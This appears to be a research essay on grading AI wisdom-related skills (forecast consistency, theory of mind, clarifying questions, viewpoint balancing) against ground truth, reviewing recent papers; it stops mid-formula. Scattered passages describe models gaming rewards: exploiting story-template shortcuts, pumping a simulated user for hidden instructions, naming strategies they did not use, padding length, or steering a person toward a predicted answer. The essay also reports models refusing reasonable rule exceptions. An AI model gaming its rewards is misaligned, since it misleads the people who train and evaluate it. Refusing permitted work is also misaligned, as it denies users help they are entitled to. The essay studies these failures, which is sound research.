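Forecasts can contradict each other, and a program can detect this at once. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) checks forecasts against ten rules of probability. The simplest is that the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 1. Another covers conditional forecasts. If Ron's candidate has a 40% chance of skipping the debate, and a 50% chance of losing if she skips it, then the chance that she skips it and loses must be 20%. If a model gives 30%, at least one of its three numbers is wrong, whether or not she attends. The paper measures the size of a contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

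Among the models tested, those that broke the conditional rule less also tended to forecast better. The correlation between violations of the rule and the Brier score was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. Violations of the simplest rule tracked forecasting performance much less closely, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Paleka and colleagues tested few models and accept that part of the link exists because stronger models are better at both following the rules and forecasting.

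Consistency would be easy to exploit as a reward, because a model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Adjusting a model's forecasts to remove contradictions made them more consistent on the rules used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other rules. The checks also can't reveal a missing scenario unless someone asks about it, since a forecaster who has never thought of a run-off can have perfectly consistent views about winning and losing.

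The checks may be more useful for testing whether short-range training helps with distant questions. Chandak and colleagues trained a model only on outcomes, then tested it on questions reaching as far as 2028. Their paper reports a 44% improvement on the trader's-profit measure. *OpenForecaster*, the team's post about the work, reports an overall improvement of only 15%. It also reports that contradictions fell by 75% on one rule but rose by 46% on the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1.

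## Which parts of perspective-taking have a right answer?

To advise Willa's children on their quarrel, an AI system has to work out what each of them thinks and wants, notice whose side of the story is missing, and decide how much weight to give each claim. Johnson and colleagues list the last two tasks as perspective seeking and viewpoint balancing. Both depend on the first task, predicting what another person believes, feels or will choose.

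A prediction about what a person thinks or will do has a right answer, because someone can ask her or watch what she does. A trainer can also grade the search for missing views when it leads to a final answer that can be checked against an answer key. But neither kind of check can settle how much each view should count.

### Imagining and asking

The psychologist William Ickes and his colleagues test how well people guess each other's thoughts and feelings. They film two people in conversation. One of them then watches the recording, stops it wherever she remembers having a thought or feeling, and reports what it was. Her partner guesses what she was thinking or feeling at each stop, and independent coders rate how closely the guesses match her reports. Her reports serve as the right answers, though the ratings also depend somewhat on the coders' opinions.

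Most people are bad at reading other people's thoughts. In an interview with Meet Innovators (2011), Ickes put average accuracy at about 20% for strangers and 30% for close friends, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Married couples do about as well as best friends. The baseline, which reflects little more than the theme of the conversation and general stereotypes, is about 5%. Knowing the particular person seems to matter. *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy* cites a 1992 experiment in which male friends read each other's thoughts better than strangers did, and neither similar personalities nor a more involved conversation explained the difference.

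People often advise imagining yourself in the other person's shoes. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments on whether this makes people more accurate at tasks such as reading emotions from faces, spotting lies and predicting a spouse's opinions. In each experiment, the researchers told one group to adopt the other person's perspective and gave a control group no such instruction. When they described some of the tasks to 336 other people, 68% expected the instruction to help. Across all the experiments, the instruction made people slightly less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

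Results varied between experiments. In one experiment with couples, imagining the partner's perspective raised the average from 4.9 to 6.0 correct predictions out of 21, but in the next one, with the same questionnaire, the average fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The control groups were also trying to predict someone else's mind, so the experiments measured what deliberate imagining adds to an ordinary guess. Imagining made people rely less on their own opinions, but whatever they used instead was no more accurate. A person's own opinion can be a good guide to their spouse's. In an older study that Eyal and colleagues cite, married people would have done better by assuming that their spouses agreed with them about everything.

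The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking about it. In each of 104 couples, one member predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate |
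|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Predictions clearly improved when people asked their partners questions. Many errors remained because the partners answered in words, which the predictors had to translate into numbers. People who asked questions about only half of the statements improved only on those statements.

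These results suggest a risk in training a model with a rubric. A criterion such as "the reply considers the sister's point of view" rewards imagining her view, which a model can do fluently without being more accurate about her. Comparing the model's prediction with the sister's own answer would avoid this problem, but it requires someone to ask her.

### Puzzles about false beliefs

Right answers are much easier to get when the questions are about fictional characters. In a classic puzzle, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. When Sally returns, she will look in the basket, because she falsely believes the marble is still there. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people "theory of mind". Harder puzzles nest the beliefs. A second-order question is about where Anne thinks Sally thinks the marble is, and a fourth-order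 question has four such layers. A program that generates the story can also generate the answer key, so RLVR works without human raters.

In *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 3,200 such questions. The training data contained no fourth-order questions, yet accuracy on them rose from 24% to 86% in the smallest model and from 29% to 83% in the standard 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o, a far larger model, scored 46%. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved from 55% to 74% on ToMi, a set of similar stories it had not been trained on.

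It is less clear what the models had learned. The smaller ones almost stopped reasoning as they improved. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter while its score on one benchmark rose from 41% to 79%. Fine-tuning on the answers alone, without written reasoning, also worked about as well as reinforcement learning. With that method, even the smallest model got 88% of the fourth-order questions right.

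The larger models kept writing out who had seen what, and some of this reasoning was useful. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini one model's reasoning with the conclusion removed, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on fourth-order questions than the much larger DeepSeek-v3, which scored 59%. But they conclude that the benchmarks may not require a model to simulate anyone's mind step by step.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning*, tested more strictly whether the skill carries over. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on every combination of three puzzle sets. One set, FANToM, consists of dialogues that people join and leave, so some of them miss things. Training on it raised accuracy on its true-or-false-style questions from 27% to 91.5%. On OpenToM, a set of longer stories that none of the models had trained on, the seven trained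 models scored between 57% and 62%, compared with 59% for the untrained model. Training also did not help with a new kind of question about the FANToM dialogues, which required listing everyone who knew a fact or could answer a question. The trained models scored 41 to 46% on these, and the untrained one scored 43%.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. ToMi's stories closely resemble the training stories, since both have characters who don't see an object being moved. The gains therefore seem to extend only to similar puzzles.

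Sarangi and Salam also found that, after training, the model did better on questions with more nesting. Before training, it got 66% of first-order questions right and 34% of fourth-order ones, as expected if nesting makes a question harder. After training on the first three orders, it got 73%, 78% and 87% on those, and 94% on the fourth order, which was not in its training data. They suspect that the model took a shortcut by exploiting some regularity in the story templates, though they did not identify which one.

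An invented story shows how a shortcut could produce this pattern. Five people are in a room with a marble. One at a time, each moves the marble to a new place and leaves. Nobody learns anything after leaving, so the answer to a nested question depends only on which of the people it names left first. Suppose a model ignores the names and always gives the marble's location at the first departure. It will be right on 20% of first-order questions, because one person in five left first. A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so the same answer will be right 80% of the time. The model therefore does better with extra nesting, even though nesting makes the puzzle harder for anyone who tracks beliefs.

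More varied stories would make such shortcuts harder to find. Larger models may also learn something more general, but neither team trained a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Even then, the answer key would still come from the rules of the story, whereas a real Sally might forget where she put the marble, or know from experience that Anne moves things.

### Predicting what real people do

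Psychology experiments provide a better answer key because they record what people actually chose. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts from hundreds of experiments with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. A model reads a transcript up to a participant's response and assigns a probability to each possible response. The logarithmic score then grades these probabilities against the participant's actual choice.

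Binz and colleagues used this score to compare base models, trained only to predict text, with versions that had gone through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. The post-trained versions predicted people worse in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. But the gap is growing. In the Qwen family, it rose from 0.02 for Qwen2's instruction-following models to 0.16 for Qwen3.5's, even though the base models kept getting better at predicting people. The post-trained models' top guesses were also right less often than the base models', so being too sure of one response doesn't alone explain the gap.

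Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found a much more lopsided result in games that last several rounds. In one such game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value with each round. The researchers tested 120 pairs of models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 human decisions from such games. They checked which model's predictions in each pair correlated better with what people did. The base model won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons.

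The base models' advantage depended on the players having already played earlier rounds together. In the first round of the bargaining game, the post-trained models won 61 of 93 comparisons, but from the second round on, the base models won 82 of 86. Post-trained models also won 57 of 71 comparisons on single-round games and 62 of 90 on choices between two lotteries.

Shapira and colleagues attribute this to raters' preference for cooperative, fair and appropriate replies, which leads a post-trained model to tend to predict behaviour that people approve of. In a single-round game, people often do play roughly the textbook strategy, but over several rounds they bluff, return favours and retaliate. Willa's children have decades of shared history, so their quarrel probably resembles the later rounds.

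Telling the models to predict what a human would do made no difference. With that instruction, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in the two games where Shapira and colleagues tried it. However, they read each prediction from next-token probabilities, so the model could not reason about the player first. A model that reasoned before answering might do better. The human players also faced AI opponents, though nobody had told them this for certain.

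The results for lotteries seem to conflict with those of Binz and colleagues, who found that post-training made predictions worse in every domain they examined. The choice of score may explain part of the difference. A model that predicts 99% whenever about 70% of people choose an option can still correlate well with their choices, but the logarithmic score penalizes it heavily for the other 30%.

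### When training favours one side

Post-training can also affect how well a model understands a view that its raters dislike. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this with everyday dilemmas that have two reasonable answers, such as one that puts the individual first and one that puts the group first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side at a time, on six such dimensions of cultural values. At several points during training, they gave the models new dilemmas and asked them to answer without being told which side to take, to answer from a given side, and to identify which answer expresses a given side.

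With simple fine-tuning, the models soon chose the favoured side on nearly all the new dilemmas when given no instruction. As training continued, they increasingly gave the same answer even when instructed to take the other side. In most of these cases, they could no longer recognise which answer the other side would give. The experiment was deliberately one-sided, whereas commercial training mixes many goals. It therefore shows what this kind of pressure can do, not how much it has affected current chatbots.

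The formula for reward training in the first section explains why a slight preference among raters can become an overwhelming one in the model. At the formula's optimum, a reward advantage of $\Delta$ multiplies the odds of a reply by

$$e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the weight of the formula's KL penalty. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward advantage of 0.1. If $\beta$ is 0.1, its probability rises to 73%. If $\beta$ is 0.02, it rises to 99.3%. This accounts for what a model says by default. It doesn't explain why the model also stops recognising the other side's answer, since the training questions never asked about that.

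The damage was fairly easy to repair. Dierking and colleagues took Llama models whose recognition had fallen almost to zero and fine-tuned them on questions about which answer expresses which side. Recognition rose to over 90% on new dilemmas, and so did the ability to answer from the other side on request. The models mostly kept their trained default. Part of this recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two kinds of question.

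### Ground truth that trainers don't use

When models predict people badly, a lack of ground truth doesn't seem to be the main cause. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a language model further trained on human responses from an earlier version of their dataset. On experiments outside its training data, it predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. Many human responses are available to train on, and at least some of the gain carries over to new tasks, but developers mostly train assistants for other purposes.

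They have reason to be careful, because a model that learns to respond as people do could start making human mistakes in its own answers. The repair by Dierking and colleagues suggests a way to avoid this. A trainer can ask for the prediction in a separate question ("what would her brother say?") and grade it against the brother's answer, while still rewarding correct answers everywhere else.

The data would limit such training. Suppose a survey finds that 60% of adults think a sibling who nursed a parent deserves more of the inheritance. A model that gives everyone a 60% chance of holding this view is perfectly calibrated, but it can't predict whether Willa's son or her daughter is more likely to hold it. Adding personal details may not help much. When Binz and colleagues told models a participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire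 answers, predictions hardly changed, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Similarly, according to research cited in *Stereotypes and Empathic Accuracy*, the less well people know someone, the more they judge that person's personality by their idea of people in general.

What people say can also differ from what they would think after reflection. Eyal and colleagues accept that self-reports can be wrong, especially when people explain their own thinking or feel pressure to give a certain answer, but they consider reports of conscious attitudes the best available predictors of behaviour. The daughter's own report is therefore a reasonable answer key for what she thinks today. But an adviser may care more about what she would think after calming down and hearing her brother out, which a survey doesn't record.

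A trainer could arrange the conversation and ask her again afterwards. This would cost much more, and her answer might depend on who led the conversation. Conversations can shift opinions even when nobody is trying to persuade. In the experiment with couples, those who discussed all 20 statements agreed more closely afterwards than the control couples did. If the AI system led the conversation, it could raise its score by talking her into the answer it had predicted.

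### Finding the missing views

The simplest way to train perspective seeking is to reward the final answer. A trainer could take a medical case with a known diagnosis and divide the evidence among a nurse, a specialist and the patient's daughter, each played by a simulator. The model chooses whom to consult and receives a reward for the right diagnosis, minus a small penalty for each consultation, as with the agents that stop to ask. This is better than rewarding the number of people consulted, because three people who know the same thing provide no more evidence than one.

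A quarrel has no diagnosis to check, but the experiment with couples suggests a partial substitute. The model could predict a person's answers before and after talking to her, and the improvement would measure how much it had learned. If it gives the view she holds a probability of 40% before the conversation and 80% afterwards, its logarithmic penalty falls by $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The test would have to include questions that the model hadn't asked her, because otherwise it could do well by asking her the test questions. In the experiment, asking about some statements didn't help with the others because the questionnaire's items were chosen to be unrelated. A person's opinions about one family quarrel are probably more closely related.

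A model also needs a reason to ask. The predictors in the control group thought they had got 12.6 answers right, but they had got only 4.9, and across all the groups people's estimates correlated only weakly with their actual scores (0.15). Somebody who believes she already knows her husband's opinions has little reason to ask about them. The scoring rules from the section on confidence apply here too, since a model can state how sure it is that the brother wants the money back, and he can say whether he does. Better calibration about other people's minds might therefore lead a model to ask more often when it needs to.

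But this signal can't show whether the model asked the right people. It would reward the model equally for learning what a distant cousin thinks and what the brother thinks. To prefer the brother, a trainer has to assume that his view matters more.

### Deciding how much each view counts

Suppose the model has talked to the whole family and can predict every answer perfectly. It correctly predicts that the son regards the money as a loan and the daughter regards it as a gift. If a signed agreement turns up, it may settle which of them is right. But neither the agreement nor even perfect predictions will settle whether the son should insist on repayment now that the daughter has lost her job.

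In stance-distribution matching, Dierking and colleagues' other proposal, the developer explicitly specifies how often each perspective should appear in a model's answers. Training then maximises the usual reward while keeping the answers close to that mix. In preliminary tests on a Llama model, the answers moved closer to the target. A judging model can estimate whether the answers match the target, but the developer chooses the target. Developers could ask the public what the mix should be, but they would still have to decide whose responses to count and how to combine them.

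## Can recognising what kind of situation one is in be graded?

Context adaptability means recognising which features make a situation like or unlike others in order to choose a method that fits. Liu and colleagues describe a closely related kind of metacognitive knowledge, knowing when and why a strategy is appropriate. If a program can check the final answer, a trainer can find which method fits by trying several and comparing the results. Without such a check, someone has to judge what kind of situation it is, and the grade depends on who that person is.

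### Deciding how long to think

Many language models can either answer at once or first write out a long chain of reasoning, which takes more time and computing power. To choose well, a model has to tell easy questions from hard ones. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) trains a model to make this choice on maths problems, without people judging which ones are hard. The model attempts each problem with and without long reasoning, and a program compares the accuracy of the two approaches.

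If $p_L$ is the model's accuracy with long reasoning and $p_S$ its accuracy without, reasoning at length is worthwhile when

$$p_L - p_S > c$$

where $c$ is the cost of the extra reasoning, measured in errors. This has the same form as the rule for handing a case to an expert. On 500 maths problems, a small model with a strict setting answered 62 quickly and got 83.8% right overall. With a looser setting, it answered 155 quickly and got 82.2% right. The looser setting saved long reasoning on 93 problems at the price of about eight more errors, and no answer key can tell a developer whether that is a good trade.

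The right choice also depends on the model. A problem that one model has to work through slowly may be trivial for a stronger one, so two well-trained models could choose differently and both be right.

Rewarding results doesn't always teach the skill. In *AdaThinking-E* (2026), a model trained with a standard algorithm soon stopped reasoning on any question, even hard ones. The algorithm spread each reward evenly over the tokens of an answer, so each token in a short answer received more reward. In *AdaptR1* (2026), a model's score on difficult questions rose above 0.6 (out of 1) as its reasoning shrank to about 80 tokens, then fell to about 0.45 as its reasoning shrank to 60.

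*AdaThinkDrive* (2025), a paper on self-driving cars, starts with scenes that people have tagged as simple or challenging. During training, it corrects these tags when the model's own results contradict them.

### Grading the plan as well as the answer

A right answer doesn't show that the model chose a good method, since it may have been lucky. *Metacognition as Reward* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore grades the reasoning as well as the answer. The model lists the knowledge that a problem requires, writes a plan, works through it, goes back for any missing knowledge, and answers. The reward is the sum of three parts, each between 0 and 1.

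| Part | Formula | Where the numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | $(k+r)/n$ | GPT-5.1 wrote the list of $n$ required items. A grading model counts the $k$ items named at the start and the $r$ recovered later. |
| Regulation | $a(1-0.3s)$ | The grading model estimates $a$, how closely the reasoning followed the plan, and sets $s$ to 1 if the model bypassed its plan. |
| Correctness | 1 or 0 | An answer key, with the grading model deciding whether a differently worded answer means the same. |

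Only the correctness part compares the output with ground truth, and a wrong answer can outscore a right one. A model that names every required item and follows its plan perfectly earns 2 points even if its answer is wrong. A model that gets the answer right after naming two of five items, with $a = 0.5$ and a shortcut, earns $0.4 + 0.35 + 1 = 1.75$. The regulation part checks whether the model followed its plan, not whether it chose a good method, so an unsuitable plan can earn full marks.

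Chen and colleagues still improved Qwen3.5-9B by training it on about 32,000 science and medicine questions. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 64.6% to 67.6%, compared with 65.0% after training on correctness alone. A smaller model gained 1.7 points, compared with 0.5 from correctness alone. Removing any one part of the reward lowered the 9B model's science and medical averages by 0.9 to 2 points, and removing the correctness part lowered them the least.

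The judge-based parts clearly helped, but it's less clear that they did so by improving metacognition. The model may simply have learned from GPT-5.1's lists which facts matter in science and medicine. The quality of the grader also mattered, since the gain in science fell from 3.8 points to 2.1 when the untrained 9B model replaced a 397-billion-parameter model as grader. Chen and colleagues report large improvements in the reasoning itself on long documents, but they measured these with the same grader they used in training.

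### Finding out what a user meant

Some requests leave out information needed to answer them. If a financial table covers 2018 and 2019, a question about "the operating loss carryforward amount" has two possible answers. The model has to recognise the ambiguity and ask which year the user means. A trainer can give the missing information to a simulated user, as in the exercise for agents that stop to ask.

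Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way, with GPT-4o as the user. Besides rewarding the final answer, they graded each clarifying question by how much the reply helped. A copy of the model that training leaves unchanged estimates the probability of the correct answer $y$ with and without the reply $u$:

$$\text{gain} = \ln P(y \mid u) - \ln P(y \mid \text{no reply})$$

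If the reply raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the gain is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. In one example, the model asked which period the user meant, learned the year, and answered correctly. When it asked for "more context" instead, the user only restated the question, and the model got the answer wrong.

Another reward gave the model 0.3 for asking about a request that the dataset marked as ambiguous. The model lost 0.3 if it didn't ask about an ambiguous request or if it asked about a clear one.

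| Qwen2.5-7B on questions about financial tables | Asks when ambiguous | Asks when clear | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to decide whether to ask | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on example dialogues | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning without the two extra rewards | 9% | 4% | 0.68 |
| Reinforcement learning with both | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

Rewarding only good answers hardly taught the model to ask clarifying questions. The fully trained model asks far more often when it should, but most of its questions are unnecessary by the dataset's labels. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests, the model would question roughly 14 ambiguous ones and 22 clear ones.

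The method assumes that the user has a definite intention for the model to discover. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes the words "know exactly what you meant" in its instructions to the simulated user. *IntentRL* (2026) defines the intention as complete and fixed throughout the conversation. But a woman who asks how to handle her brother may not yet know whether she wants her money back or an apology. She would then have no definite intention to discover, though a good question might help her decide.

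Simulated users can also be too helpful. In early experiments for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), an agent learned to ask repeatedly whether the user had anything to add, because the simulator responded by revealing more of its instructions. The researchers switched to a stricter simulator for training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real users may give noisier replies. They also note that the ambiguity labels reflect annotators' judgement, so the model may work less well for people who phrase things differently.

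### Norms that depend on the setting

A patient's test results may go to her specialist but usually not to her employer. Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, explains such differences by the norms of each setting. *Context Reasoner* (2025) lists the relevant features: whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and on what conditions it is shared. A program can check a model's decision against a table of permitted combinations, but the table records what a community or its laws accept.

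Such norms seem fairly easy to teach. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) used only about 700 synthetic examples to train models that disclosed much less information inappropriately and still completed their tasks. The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a human-annotated benchmark. Untrained models may recognise when to share private information but not when to withhold it. In the simulated conversations in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (Ebead, Formanek and Leibo, 2026), language models shared private information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who weren't entitled to it.

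Professional codes provide a more formal answer key. Medical guidance lets a doctor withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, while a lawyer owes honesty to the court first and the client second. *ContextAdapt* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) bases 107 scenarios on 24 professional and regulatory documents, covering honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. The actions recommended by twelve models scored an average of 95.9% for agreement with the codes, but the share of responses that gave the correct professional justification ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% between models.

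A second experiment varied the stakes without changing which rule applied, so a model with this skill should have given the same advice at both levels. On honesty towards patients, Llama 3.1 70B scored 100% when the stakes were high and 8.8% when they were low. On medical confidentiality, Gemma 3 27B scored 30.0% when the stakes were high and 92.5% when they were low. Higher stakes made both models more likely to disclose information, which was right in the first case and wrong in the second. A trainer who rewarded models simply for responding to context would miss this fault.

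Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi don't treat the codes as moral ground truth, and no professional checked their scenarios. Codes also differ between countries. For everyday morality, where there is no code, researchers have collected judgements from crowd workers. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), most of the 1.75 million moral judgements used to train a model called Delphi came from educated workers in the United States.

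### Situational judgement tests

Employers and medical schools use situational judgement tests to assess the same skill in people. A typical question describes a problem at work, such as a nurse seeing a colleague skip a safety check, and asks the candidate to choose from several responses or rank them. Test developers often base the marks on expert consensus. If seven out of ten senior nurses would speak to the colleague first, two would go to the manager and one would wait, the three responses might earn 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 marks.

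A key like this is easy to use in training once it exists, and it rules out plainly bad responses. But candidates score highest by predicting the panel's most popular choice, so one who notices something that most of the panel overlooked loses marks for it. Test developers can instead give credit for responses that correlate with better job performance later. This is closer to ground truth, although the measure of performance is often a supervisor's opinion.

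Expert consensus is better evidence when the experts have had feedback on their own judgments. Senior nurses have probably seen what happens when someone skips a check. Family therapists get much less such feedback, so their agreement may reflect their training more than results.

### When a rule should give way

No rule covers every case, so a wise person sometimes makes an exception. *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral, 2025) compared 303 American adults with 13 models on ten problems where an exception might be justified. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has said not to pay more than $10, and the flour costs $10.01. Of the people asked, 92.3% would buy it. Across the problems, the models refused to make exceptions far more often than people did.

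Fine-tuning on people's answers made the models more flexible. GPT-4o's refusal rates differed from the human rates by an average of 42.6 points before training, 29.3 after training on yes-or-no answers, and 15.9 after training on 50 people's explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash ended up closer to the human rates after training on yes-or-no answers (16.2 points) than on explanations (21.9), although the paper's abstract calls explanations critical.

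An answer closer to people's judgments isn't always more correct. The flour problem has a checkable answer, because the friend can say whether she would have wanted the flour. In another problem, a family earned one dollar too much to qualify for welfare benefits, and 79.1% of participants approved the benefits anyway. Whoever wrote the rule could explain its purpose, but couldn't settle whether it is fair to help this family and refuse one that earns two dollars too much.

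*Blind Refusal* (2026) separates exceptions that serve a rule's purpose from those that challenge the rule itself. During a fire drill, for example, a staff member might take a wheelchair user through an emergency-only exit because the accessible route is blocked. This breaks the rule as written but serves its purpose, so a grader can use the purpose as a rough standard. The purpose gives a grader no such standard when the objection is that the people bound by the rule had no say in making it.

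*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that 19 of 22 models leaned towards following the rule when a scenario had no added details, and that newer releases from most developers did so more strongly. Adding details about consequences, emotions or relationships moved most models towards breaking the rule. This shift could be sensible adaptation, or the models could be too easily swayed by sad stories. A grader would have to decide whether the added details should matter before it could tell which.

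### Rewarding the strategy together with the output

Johnson and colleagues propose asking a model for both its metacognitive strategy and its output, and rewarding it only when both are correct. To be rewarded, Daphne, the cardiologist, would have to recognise her own ignorance and call the right colleague. She would not be rewarded if she called him only from habit. In another version, the model first learns to choose strategies and then to carry them out.

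The proposal responds to a weakness in ordinary training, which usually scores outputs and not the reasoning behind them. Johnson and colleagues warn that an output can please a judge for the wrong reasons. A system trained this way would often copy a wise person's decisions without being wise itself, and might fail when copying doesn't help.

But someone has to label which cases call for humility. For Daphne, a hospital could compare the results of consulting and not consulting on many similar patients, much as a trainer compares long and short reasoning in maths. For Willa's quarrelling children, there are no such results to compare. Johnson and colleagues suggest using what a wise human would do, or whether the model's explanation is acceptable, but both require judges who can already recognise wisdom. One panel might think the quarrel calls for humility because the adviser has heard only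 one side, while another might think it calls for firmness because one child is bullying the other. If both strategies could lead to good advice, each panel's reward would penalise the one it hadn't chosen.

A model could also name a strategy without using it. It might settle on its advice first and then add that the case calls for humility, because that combination earns the reward. A trainer could test for this by replacing the named strategy with a different one and checking whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the model probably wasn't using the strategy. This test doesn't require anyone to judge which strategy is wise, so a model that faithfully follows a foolish strategy would pass it.

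## What stands in for ground truth when viewpoints must be balanced?

Of the six skills, viewpoint balancing has the least ground truth to check against. An AI adviser could know all the facts of the quarrel between Willa's children and predict what each of them will say, and it would still have to decide how much the son's claim to repayment should count now that his sister has lost her job. A trainer who wants to reward good balancing therefore needs a substitute for ground truth, and every substitute in use relies on somebody's opinion or a comparison between opinions.

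### No truth, hidden truth or enough agreement

People who discuss whether balance has a right answer often run together three separate claims:

- No truth exists about how much each interest should count.
- A truth exists, but nobody can observe it.
- People agree enough for practical purposes, whether or not a truth exists.

If no truth exists, a panel's verdict measures only the panel's opinion, and hiring more raters makes that measurement more precise. If a truth exists but nobody can observe it, nobody can check the raters' accuracy, and averaging their ratings doesn't remove an error they share. Researchers can test only whether raters agree, which they do in some cases but not others. For example, nearly everyone would reject advice that ignores the sister completely, but far fewer would agree on how much of a $10,000 loan she should repay.

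Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They point out that people also disagree about history and medicine, where there are plainly facts, and that many moral disputes come from factual mistakes or self-interest. On this view, agreement between careful judges with different interests is some evidence of the truth. Sceptics reply that experiments can settle a medical dispute, whereas nobody has described an observation that would show that a panel had given the son's claim too much weight. They also suspect that evolution and upbringing would have given people the same moral intuitions whether or not those intuitions were true. A trainer doesn't have to settle this debate. She has no independent way to check her judges even if moral truths exist, and she can mark down a reply that misstates the sister's position whether or not they do, because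 that is a factual error.

### Trained human raters

Psychologists have graded this kind of reasoning in people for years. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked people to write down their thoughts about a recent conflict. Two raters scored each text on five themes: intellectual humility, recognition that the world changes, other people's perspectives, the search for a compromise, and conflict resolution. A theme scores 1 if the writer never mentions it, 2 for one brief mention and 4 if the writer describes one instance in depth. Scores of 3 and 5 are for several mentions, but the raters rarely used them.

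The raters agreed fairly well. For every theme, a statistic called Kendall's W was above 0.84, where 1 means that the raters rank the texts identically. With only two raters, however, W is related to the ordinary rank correlation $\rho$ between their scores by

$$W = \frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

so raters whose scores were unrelated would still get 0.5. A W of 0.84 corresponds to a correlation of 0.68, which is decent but less impressive than it sounds. A person's own score was less stable. Scores from two sessions about six weeks apart had a correlation of 0.48, probably in part because people wrote about a different conflict each time.

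This scoring method measures whether and how thoroughly a writer considers the other side, but not whether she gives it the right weight. Someone who describes his sister's position in depth and then dismisses it scores as well on the perspectives theme as someone who lets it change his mind. The method also treats compromise as part of wisdom by giving points for seeking it, but compromise may be the wrong advice if one child is bullying the other. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, Brienza, Kung and colleagues similarly suggest that the major tests of wisdom appear biased and may not capture balance at all.

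Length may raise the score too. In *Social class and wise reasoning about interpersonal conflicts*, Brienza and Grossmann (2017) analysed interviews in which adults from Michigan discussed letters to an advice columnist about quarrels between siblings, friends and spouses. Each extra 100 words was associated with a wise-reasoning score about 0.2 standard deviations higher, after controlling for education, gender and cognitive ability. This may be because wiser people have more to say. But a language model can easily add 100 words, and it will do so if longer replies earn more reward.

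These problems matter much less in the original research, because participants had nothing to gain by mentioning the five themes. In Grossmann and colleagues' main experiment, 149 people kept a diary for four weeks. Those who wrote about themselves in the third person ("Chris thinks...") reasoned more wisely about a new conflict afterwards, according to raters who didn't know which group each writer was in. This increase probably reflects a real change in how they thought. The same increase in a model trained on the raters' scores would be much weaker evidence of such a change, since the model might only have learned to mention the themes.

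### Model judges and rubrics

Human raters are too slow and expensive to mark all the replies a model writes in training, so developers mostly use another model as the judge. Johnson and colleagues accept this for tests of wisdom if the model's scores converge with those of human raters. The level of agreement depends on the question. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on whether a chatbot had given in to a user. They matched 98% of the time in debates, where each side's position was explicit, but only 86% of the time in ethical conversations, where views were more often implied. Corrected for chance agreement, the figures were 0.92 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. It is also easier to judge whether a chatbot gave in than whether it weighed two people's interests fairly.

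Some researchers train on a judge's marks without making any such comparison. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, trained models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The reward was

$$R = R_{\text{game}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{reasoning}}$$

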